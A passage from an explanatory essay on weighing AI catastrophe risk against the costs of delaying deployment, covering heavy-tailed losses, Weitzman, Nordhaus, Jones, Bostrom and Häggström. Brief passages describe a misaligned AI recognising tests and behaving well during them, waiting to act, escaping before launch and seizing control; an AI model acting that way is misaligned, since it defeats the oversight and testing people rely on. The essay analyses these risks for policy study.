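In the invented case so far, either everyone dies or nobody does. AI disasters could instead come in any size, and the expected loss would then be an average over all of them. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme losses are common enough to make up much of that average, so an analyst can study hundreds of past incidents and still know little about the expected loss.

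### How the tail supplies the average

The usual example of a heavy-tailed distribution is a power law, in which

P(loss above x) = (m ÷ x)^α

for any x above a minimum loss m. The exponent α governs how quickly large losses become rare. At α = 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. At α = 1, it is only ten times less likely.

Sorting disasters into bands by death toll (1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on) shows how the average depends on α. At α = 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the band below it, so the total soon levels off. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite if death tolls have no upper limit. Below 1, each band adds more than the one below it.

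When α is above 1, the worst fraction q of cases accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula and applies it to the share of a country's wealth that its richest people hold.

| α | Share of the mean from the worst 1% | From the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% |
| 1.05 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 or less | The mean is infinite | The mean is infinite |

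A developer who fixes faults as they turn up will mostly fix the common ones. Preventing the mildest 99% of incidents would remove only 54% of the expected loss at α = 1.2, and 20% at α = 1.05.

An average taken from past incidents will usually be too low. If α is 1.2, a record of 100 independent incidents has about an even chance of including none of the worst 0.7% of cases, which account for 44% of the true mean. Averaging the means of many such records would give about the right answer, but only because a few records would include an extreme loss and have means far too high, while most would have means that are too low.

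### Wars and pandemics

Some real disasters have tails this heavy. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts of the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found a tail exponent of about 0.63, which would make the mean death toll infinite if there were no upper limit on deaths. The true mean is finite because a war can't kill more people than are alive.

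*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes a way to estimate the average of any loss with a very high but finite ceiling. Researchers who applied it to death tolls first stretched the scale so that small tolls hardly moved and the ceiling moved to infinity. They then used extreme value theory to fit a heavy tail to the stretched figures, and converted the result back to actual deaths. The resulting average, called the shadow mean, includes disasters that the fitted tail predicts but that have not yet happened.

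For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with deaths scaled to today's population, the historical average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.85 and 2.88 times the historical average. Raising the ceiling from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by only 9%.

The same method gave a smaller correction for disease. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked at 72 epidemics since 429 BC and raised the estimated average death toll from 4.9 million to 7 million. The median epidemic killed 76,000. Their estimate of the tail exponent α is imprecise because it depends on only about 25 epidemics. One standard error either way gives a range of about 0.47 to 0.91.

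Cirillo and Taleb stress that no one could have inferred the ceiling from the data alone. A tail that stops at the world's population looks the same as one that goes on forever until death tolls approach the billions, and no observations are that large. We have to get the ceiling from knowing that the numbers count deaths, which can't exceed the number of people alive.

### The dismal theorem

A heavy tail can also come from ignorance about a process, even if the process itself has thin tails. Weitzman (2009) proved a result about this, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

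1. Let C be consumption in the distant future, with today's level set at 1. The logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose centre is known but whose spread is not.
2. Researchers learn about the spread from n observations. They start from a prior that gives a spread s a weight proportional to s^−k, where k stands for the strength of their prior knowledge.
3. However many observations they make, they can never quite rule out a large spread. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible gives a heavier tail than any single bell curve has. The probability density at a log-consumption of −y falls only as y^−(n + k).
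4. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^−η to a person, where η measures aversion to risk and is often put at about 2. The poorer the person, the more the unit is worth. At a log-consumption of −y it is worth e^(ηy), which grows exponentially.
5. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit in the future is the sum of these values, each weighted by its probability. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power of y, so the sum is infinite, for any finite amount of data.

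If researchers knew the spread exactly, the same sum would be finite. Weitzman treats the infinite result as a stand-in for what society would pay to avoid catastrophe.

He doesn't think anyone should take the infinity literally, and he removes it by setting a floor under consumption, below which people count as dead. The floor depends on w, the value people place on survival, measured in multiples of current consumption. The expected value is then finite for any given w, but by the theorem it rises without limit as w does.

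His own example shows how much depends on w. With η = 2, his formulas imply that a society facing a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe would pay this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

p × w ÷ (1 + p × w)

If p is 0.5% and w is 1,000, the share is 83%. If w is 100, roughly what studies suggest for an individual life, the share falls to 33%. Weitzman thinks the figure for a whole civilisation is presumably much higher than 100, but says nobody knows how much higher. As w grows, the share approaches 100% even for a tiny risk.

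### What the theorem needs

The most detailed reply came from another economist, William Nordhaus, whose *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) distinguishes strong from weak tail dominance. He illustrates them with a building code for earthquakes. Planners might start with the worst earthquake expected in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then consider the 1,000-year earthquake, the 10,000-year one and so on. Under weak dominance, rarer earthquakes matter a good deal, but the safe distance eventually settles. Under strong dominance, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so there is no best policy. The dismal theorem is a case of strong dominance, and Nordhaus argues that the theorem holds only under very special assumptions.

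One assumption that can make rare, extreme losses dominate the average is that losses become infinitely bad as consumption nears zero. Under this assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million, which no society would do. Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so, just as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a death.

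The infinity comes from the part of the theorem's tail where value grows faster than probability shrinks, which starts at a log-consumption of about −(n + k) ÷ η. If n + k is 100 and η is 2, this happens once consumption has fallen below a billionth of a trillionth of today's. Everyone would have died long before then, so this part of the sum doesn't describe anything that could happen to anyone. If n + k is only 10, it starts at around 0.7% of today's consumption, which would be deadly but is a possible level of consumption. The theorem is therefore more troubling where people know very little.

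The theorem also requires the uncertain quantity to have no upper limit. Nordhaus cites a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that, with a finite limit, extreme losses no longer strongly dominate the average. He interprets ancient climate records as showing that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

He then looked for very heavy tails in economic history. He estimated exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5 for falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and in a second data set. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. These estimates are weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because the countries could trade with neighbours and receive aid from them, and because a record with no worldwide collapse in it tends to understate the tail.

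His remaining objection is that the theorem does not include any policy for reducing the loss. This applies to any argument based on the size of a loss. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected loss would not affect what we should do.

Weitzman anticipated the proposal to set a bound. He replied that a bound replaces infinity with a very large number whose size depends on the bound chosen, and that nobody can justify that choice. He accepted one exception, for cases in which strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form.

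### What carries over to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible disasters on the scale of climate change, though he thought climate change was by far the most worrying. Nordhaus also mentioned "robotic enslavement" as a possible case. Because AI lacks relevant history, it is among the cases where the theorem has the most force.

The expected loss is finite, however, when the argument counts only people alive today. That version gives every life the same value, so the loss cannot exceed the value of eight billion lives, or $10,000 trillion in the invented case. Weitzman allowed this exception because the number of people alive is roughly known. Using the American value per life raises the limit only about elevenfold. Counting future generations raises it enormously, and Weitzman's objection that such limits are arbitrary then applies again.

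A ceiling on losses makes the expected loss finite but doesn't make it easy to estimate. Suppose the death tolls of AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people follow a power law, and any draw above eight billion means everyone dies. The figures below are illustrative.

| α | Average deaths per disaster | Chance that a disaster kills everyone | Share of the average from that outcome | Value of preventing one disaster |
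|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 million | 1 in 14,000 | 40% | $1.8 trillion |
| 0.8 | 116,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 21% | $145 billion |
| 1.0 | 17,000 | 1 in 8 million | 6% | $21 billion |
| 1.2 | 5,800 | 1 in 190 million | 0.7% | $7 billion |

If the one-year delay were certain to prevent one such disaster, it would be worth its $1 trillion cost only in the top row. Even there, it would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points, less than the 0.01 needed to break even on extinction alone. The delay would be worth its cost only because it would also prevent smaller disasters.

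So the decision can depend on whether α is 0.6 or 0.8, and data from 25 major epidemics were not enough to distinguish the two values. AI has no record of disasters on this scale. Forecasts of a single model's rare outputs cannot make up for that, because they estimate the number of failures rather than deaths.

Small incidents would be a poor guide to the largest possible losses unless the same process produced both. A system that had seized control might face little further resistance, which would make total loss more likely than a power law predicts. But people might also respond far more forcefully to large disasters than to small ones, which would make total loss less likely. Estimating the probability of total loss therefore requires estimating something like Carlsmith's fifth premise, that costly failures grow until people can no longer stop them.

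### Pricing disasters that have not happened

When there is no record of past losses, analysts can write disaster scenarios and ask specialists to estimate the losses. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar routine for advanced AI.

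An agency writes a story of one catastrophe, setting out each step and each actor. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost on average. The agency adds these estimates to those for other imagined events and for real ones, publishes the result, and starts on another story. Because the underwriters work separately, they are free to decide that a frightening story almost never comes true.

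Carpenter and colleagues model the losses as a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each brings a loss drawn from some distribution. The expected loss per year is then

frequency × mean loss

added up over all the kinds of event. An analyst who never speculates would still notice some fraction π of the imagined risk, and would underestimate the total by (1 − π) × frequency × mean loss.

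An invented scenario that should happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. Without the written scenario, an analyst who would have noticed only 30% of that risk would miss $1.4 billion a year. But underwriters who use the scenario might still overlook a one in 1,000 chance that the event kills everyone. Under the values assumed in this example, that possibility adds $10 trillion to the event's mean loss and raises the expected loss to $52 billion a year. A written scenario gives people a specific event to price, but they still have to judge how likely and how severe its most extreme outcomes are.

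The mathematics also excludes the heaviest tails. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the mean loss is finite and derive their results from the moment-generating function, a formula that gives the mean, the variance and all the higher averages of a distribution. Weitzman defines a heavy tail as one for which that function is infinite. An unbounded power law therefore violates the assumptions Carpenter and colleagues make, but losses capped at everyone's death satisfy them.

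Other assumptions are less secure. The model assumes that events are independent, so one attack doesn't make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues concede that a newly discovered exploit could set off a series of attacks. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, although the disasters are imagined and so no real outcomes correct the estimates. If all the underwriters err in the same direction, more rounds will not help. Extinction also fits the model awkwardly because it can happen only once. At a rate of 5% a year, the expected number of extinctions in 20 years is one under the model, but the chance of extinction in that time is 63%. The difference is negligible at the low rates in the invented case.

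The estimate leaves out risks that nobody has imagined. With AI, this gap may not be accidental, because a misaligned system could select actions that people have not thought to watch for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret for this reason, although fewer people could then check them.

They set out the procedure but do not use it to estimate losses from AI. If someone did, its detail could help estimate how much loss a delay in deployment would prevent, which is the number the tail-risk argument most lacks. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm, and that most published measurements concern what models can do, which is only an input to risk. A complete scenario shows where somebody could break the chain. Underwriters could price each scenario twice, once for deployment now and once for deployment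 after a year's delay, and use the difference to estimate what the delay prevents. Both prices would omit risks that nobody has imagined. This would not distort the comparison if the delay left those risks unchanged, but it would undervalue the delay if another year of research removed some of them.

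## Comparing deployment now with delay

Delaying deployment also has a cost for the people who wait. The $1 trillion assumed for this cost so far in the hypothetical case excludes lives that AI might save and a possible large rise in incomes.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Before his work on safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal published the paper in 2024. In its simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI system raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth it as long as

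g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. Growth of 10% exceeds the cost of 6%, so the society should run the system. At a yearly risk of 2% the cost would be 12%, and it should never switch the system on. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sharply the answer can change.

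Growth raises v, since richer people have more to lose and less use for another dollar. The society should stop once v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Consumption would then have to grow 55-fold before v reached 10, which would take 40 years and carry a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

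The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and the paper's other figures, a person who consumes c times today's American average has a welfare of 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise the average American's welfare by only a sixth, which doesn't justify a large risk of dying. Poorer people are further below the ceiling, so they would accept a larger risk.

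Jones also considers a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for an AI that raises growth to 10%, or for one that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
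|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate matters so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. The model discounts future welfare by 2% a year, half of it for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of good years worth a third more. A 75% chance of that longer stream has the same expected value as the original one, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%.

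A society that barely discounts the future becomes more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but it can accept more risk if AI also lengthens lives. At γ = 2, the limit for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. But Jones still gets a limit of 50% in a simpler case where AI doubles everyone's lifespan and the number of births stays fixed.

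All these limits apply to a choice between adopting AI and giving it up forever. Every limit in the table is above the 1% total risk in the invented case, so a society with these values should adopt AI if those are the only options. It might still do better to wait a year first if the risk is falling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to let safety improve during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pauses were worthwhile.

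### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people. He counts only people alive now, and most of the delays he supports are shorter than ten years, whereas his 2003 argument justified delays of millions of years. He compares building superintelligence with surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than with Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

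He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

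(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the left-hand side would be (1 − x) × 60 and the limit would be 33%. At the 1% risk in the invented case, AI would need to add only about five months.

As with Jones's limits, this says nothing about whether to wait. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year as safety research goes on, while people continue to die of other causes. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

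p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1 in 1,400. The speed of safety progress is r, which is about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year. The yearly falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. While the risk is above p*, another year of research removes more danger than ordinary mortality adds. With a 10% yearly fall, p* is 19%. The table shows some of the resulting waits.

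| Yearly fall in risk | 1% risk today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

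Waiting achieves little if safety research is making no progress, and a short wait is enough if research is going very well. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. The hypothetical case, a 1.0% risk that falls by a tenth in a year, belongs in the first column, where launching now is best.

Discounting future years makes waiting more attractive if the only benefit of launching is a longer life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%. For a system with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best launch date moves from today to 29 years from now.

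A better life after launch moves the best date earlier again. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best date for the same system is today, even with the 3% discount. This effect is limited because people must survive the launch to benefit. If the risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, since waiting improves the chance of reaching that future.

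The best launch date also differs between people. Anyone old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safe one, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would favour launching later, because an early launch would put young people at great risk for little benefit to the old. Bostrom rejects that view and points out that old people seem to reject it too. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of one more year of life they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds would part with a month at most.

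The model does overstate how many people would die during a short wait. A death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy, but among eight billion people it means 200 million deaths a year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is 62 million, because most people alive today are decades from death. With the real death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, p* is about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so this correction applies mainly to waits of a few years, which he usually recommends. It does not change the result for the invented case, where the risk is only 1%.

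### The invented delay, with deaths included

If AI would end all deaths, delaying it by a year would let 62 million people die and save an expected 8 million from extinction. Counting only lives, the delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.78 percentage points to break even, nearly eight times the reduction it achieves. Including the delay's $1 trillion cost, equivalent to 800,000 lives at the values used so far, raises the break-even reduction only to 0.79 points.

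Few people expect AI to end death in its first year, so the table shows how the result changes if AI prevents only some deaths. The results include the $1 trillion, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 points |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.09 points |
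| 25% | 16 million | 0.20 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.40 points |
| All | 62 million | 0.79 points |

The delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so it is the better choice if AI would prevent less than about 13% of deaths, or 12% if the $1 trillion is included. Delay would still lead to avoidable deaths even if the cures took time to arrive. If new treatments would otherwise take ten years to reach patients, a one-year delay would make that eleven, and the avoidable deaths would occur in the eleventh year.

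Counting lives equally also favours launching, because many of the people who die each year are old. Suppose AI postponed each death by x years instead of preventing it. The 62 million people who died during the delay would lose x years each, and the 8 million saved from extinction would gain 40 + x each. The total losses and gains are equal when x is about six. If AI gave everyone only three more years, which would still be a historic medical achievement, a year's delay would be worth accepting for the fall in extinction risk.

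The size of the total risk matters much more once the deaths AI might prevent are counted. When the only cost of delay was $1 trillion, removing a tenth of the risk justified delay on all four forecasts compared earlier. If AI would end all deaths, removing a tenth of the risk justifies a year's delay only if the total risk is at least about 8%. Of the four forecasts, only the concerned group's 20% is that high.

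### What the life-years leave out

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that it leaves out people not yet born. In the invented case, including even a modest future reverses the result. Suppose we also count future centuries, each with a 20% risk of extinction, as in the earlier comparison of ways to value the loss. The delay is then worth $125 trillion, while its cost, at $1.25 million a life, is about $79 trillion even if AI would have ended every death.

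With a vast future at stake, ordinary deaths during a delay hardly affect the comparison. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) sets up the trade-off this way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, since a superintelligent system could also defend people against bioweapons, nuclear war or other AI systems. Ord's estimate of a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century is roughly 0.03 percentage points a year. If a successful AI would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would add 0.03 points while reducing AI risk by 0.1 points. Someone who thinks other dangers add up to more than 0.1 points a year, and that AI would end them, should launch now even when the vast future is counted.

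Bostrom says openly that his analysis considers only existing people. He leaves the wider question for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause and fears that decision-makers will take the conclusion without the conditions. Bostrom's surgery comparison does make that easier, because he presents it as the right way to think about superintelligence without reminding readers that it holds only if future generations don't count.

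People alive today also care about more than how long and how well they live. They may want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom considers affection between relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to be safe. That leaves out any wish for humanity to survive. Häggström guesses that the average person would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and people do accept small risks of death for much smaller rewards, though someone who takes a risky job isn't also risking everyone else's life.

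He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he notes that the paper never mentions consent. Delay is also imposed on people, including patients whom AI might have cured. The two impositions differ somewhat, because a patient who dies during the delay dies of a disease they already had, while a failed launch kills healthy people who may not have wanted it.

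In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Two very different launches then pass the go/no-go inequality. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone, and the other is certain to kill 97% of people. Survivors of either would live for 1,400 years, so both launches raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would regard the certain killing of 7.8 billion people for the benefit of the other 240 million as monstrous.

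A defender can reasonably reply that the inequality measures only life expectancy, and that there are other reasons not to kill most of humanity, such as the unfairness to the victims. But a defender who says this concedes that a rise in life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is acceptable. The reply also doesn't justify the gamble, which is arguably worse than killing most of humanity for certain, because it will probably leave no one alive. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his model. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction exactly like the death of a tenth of the population, and he says that people who see extinction as worse might set stricter limits.

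In the longer models, the best launch date still carries a large risk. If a model includes discounting, a better life after launch and some risk aversion, a system whose risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year should be launched after 8.4 years, when it would still have a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

### Whether the cures are any less speculative than the catastrophe

Nobody has a tested theory of what superintelligence would do for medicine or of how it might kill people. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years describes an outcome he thinks is possible, and he considers it conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections. When he calculates how long to wait, however, he assumes that everyone gets this benefit if the launch succeeds. A launch could avoid killing anyone and still leave most people without access to the treatments, or under the rule of whoever controlled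 the system.

Doubts about how powerful AI will be should lower both the expected deaths from a catastrophe and the expected deaths that AI would prevent. Suppose the 1% total risk in the invented case is the product of a 10% chance that the system is powerful enough to transform the world and a 10% chance that such a system kills everyone. The deaths the system would prevent must then also be multiplied by 10%. Even if a transformative system would end all deaths, the delay would lead to at most about 6 million expected deaths. The delay is still slightly better, because it would prevent about 8 million expected deaths, compared with those 6 million plus money worth 800,000 lives. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely because they doubt that AI will be very powerful cannot then count all 62 million deaths against the delay.

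Another person might be sure that the system will be powerful and almost sure that it will be safe. That person can count nearly all the lost cures against the delay, so two people with the same 1% estimate of the risk can reasonably disagree about waiting.

Superintelligence is also only one route to longer lives. Medical research continues during a delay, perhaps with the help of narrower, less risky AI tools. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would make much longer delays worthwhile, because fewer people would die while they waited. He works through a case in which the breakthrough has already happened, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a large gap, because his argument for speed depends on superintelligence being the best hope for people now alive.

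### Why he would pause at the last moment

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

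On that schedule, there should be no pause if the initial risk is 1%. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, about 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and just over six years if it is 80%. The pause lengths cluster because each pause ends when the research slows down. A 16-month pause roughly halves the risk, so a system with an initial risk of 50% would launch with a risk of 26%.

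He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and developing the system quickly is as important as pausing before launch. In another scenario, a capable system is five years away, safety work before then reduces the risk by only 5% a year, and the risk today is 20%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 16 months, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. The paper can be cited in support of a pause, but it often also supports racing to the point where the pause begins.

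This conclusion depends on assumed rates of progress. Access to the finished system would help researchers find ordinary faults. It would help much less if the system recognised their tests and behaved well during them, and such a system would also be of little help in finding faults. If the fast early progress does not come, racing ahead gives up years of safety work for little benefit. The scenarios also leave out the danger that a capable system escapes or does harm before its launch. Since developers already use their most advanced models internally, the period he calls a pause may involve much deployment.

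### Waiting for information

Delay can be worthwhile even if it makes the technology no safer, because people may learn whether it is dangerous before they commit to it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. They assume a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and each industry using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to go back. The damage is one to five times what the industry produces.

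Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The least dangerous industries should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its power. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices a smaller share of it. This holds only when the possible damage is large. In industries where the damage would be less than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

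Companies left to themselves would adopt new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries use it. For AI, that would mean delaying only some uses, which gives up much less of the benefit than delaying all of them. This would work less well against a misaligned system that could do its damage from any industry allowed to use it.

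Their model differs from Bostrom's in that delay causes lost output but no lost lives. It also assumes that people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed however little they use it. Gans (2024) shows how much depends on that assumption. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, then faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, and the case for speed is stronger still if they can reverse the adoption. This is a good argument for trying out systems whose worst failures are survivable. With a system that might cause extinction, however, the first serious harm could leave nobody to learn from it, and a misaligned system that was waiting for a chance to act would look as safe as an aligned one in the meantime.

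In the invented case, whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how reliably the study identifies dangerous systems. Suppose the 1% risk comes from a 10% chance that the system is of a dangerous kind, and a system of that kind has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that AI would end all deaths, and that a year of study would always identify a dangerous system. Holding back the dangerous systems would save an expected 80 million lives, more than the 62 million lost during the year. The difference of 18 million would cover the expected deaths from nearly three more years of work in the cases where the study found a problem. But if the study caught only half of the dangerous systems, it would save an expected 40 million lives, fewer than the delay would lose.

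Bostrom gets a similar result when he adds tests to his own model. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes four times out of five, but they improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, by up to 3.6%. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises slightly. A pause of fixed length cannot adapt to test results. Its supporters would do better to specify which findings would end or extend it, though this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

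### How a pause can backfire

The calculations so far assume that one careful person can choose the launch date. In practice, companies and governments would have to bring about a pause, and Bostrom lists many ways they could make things worse. They might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The work might move to less cautious countries, secret programmes, or exempt armed forces. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, making progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ended.

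A small chance that delay raises the risk can cancel its benefit. Suppose the one-year delay has a 90% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by 1 point because the work moves somewhere less careful. On average, the delay then raises the risk by 0.01 points, even before counting its other drawbacks. These figures are invented, but a proposal for a delay needs to estimate the possible increase in risk as well as the possible reduction.

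A pause might also never end. If only living people count and AI would have given them 1,400 years each, they would lose nearly as much from a permanent ban as from extinction. A 1% chance that a one-year pause became permanent would then mean an expected loss of close to 80 million lives, more than the 62 million lost to the year's delay itself. If the vast number of people who could live in the future also count, a ban that lasted a few centuries would be a minor loss as long as humanity survived it. Both sides in this dispute often fear an irreversible mistake, but they disagree about whether that mistake would be deploying AI or pausing it.

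The danger of a pause depends on who imposes it. A government moratorium could last too long or push the work towards the military. An international ban could prevent that shift, but enforcing it might take intrusive global controls, and it would be the hardest kind of pause to lift. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. Few lives would be lost to the delay, since the rival would supply the cures soon afterwards. But he estimates that the leaders are only a few months ahead, which is too short for the 16-month pause in his scenario. To complete it, the leader would need its rivals to stop as well. He suggests that American and Chinese developers might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

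## Checking whether the argument rests on tiny probabilities

Every comparison so far has multiplied a probability by a loss. If the probability is small enough and the loss large enough, the same calculation can imply that people should hand money to a stranger who is almost certainly lying. Critics say that people who worry about AI catastrophe are making this mistake.

### How the mugger wins

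In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. For scale, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

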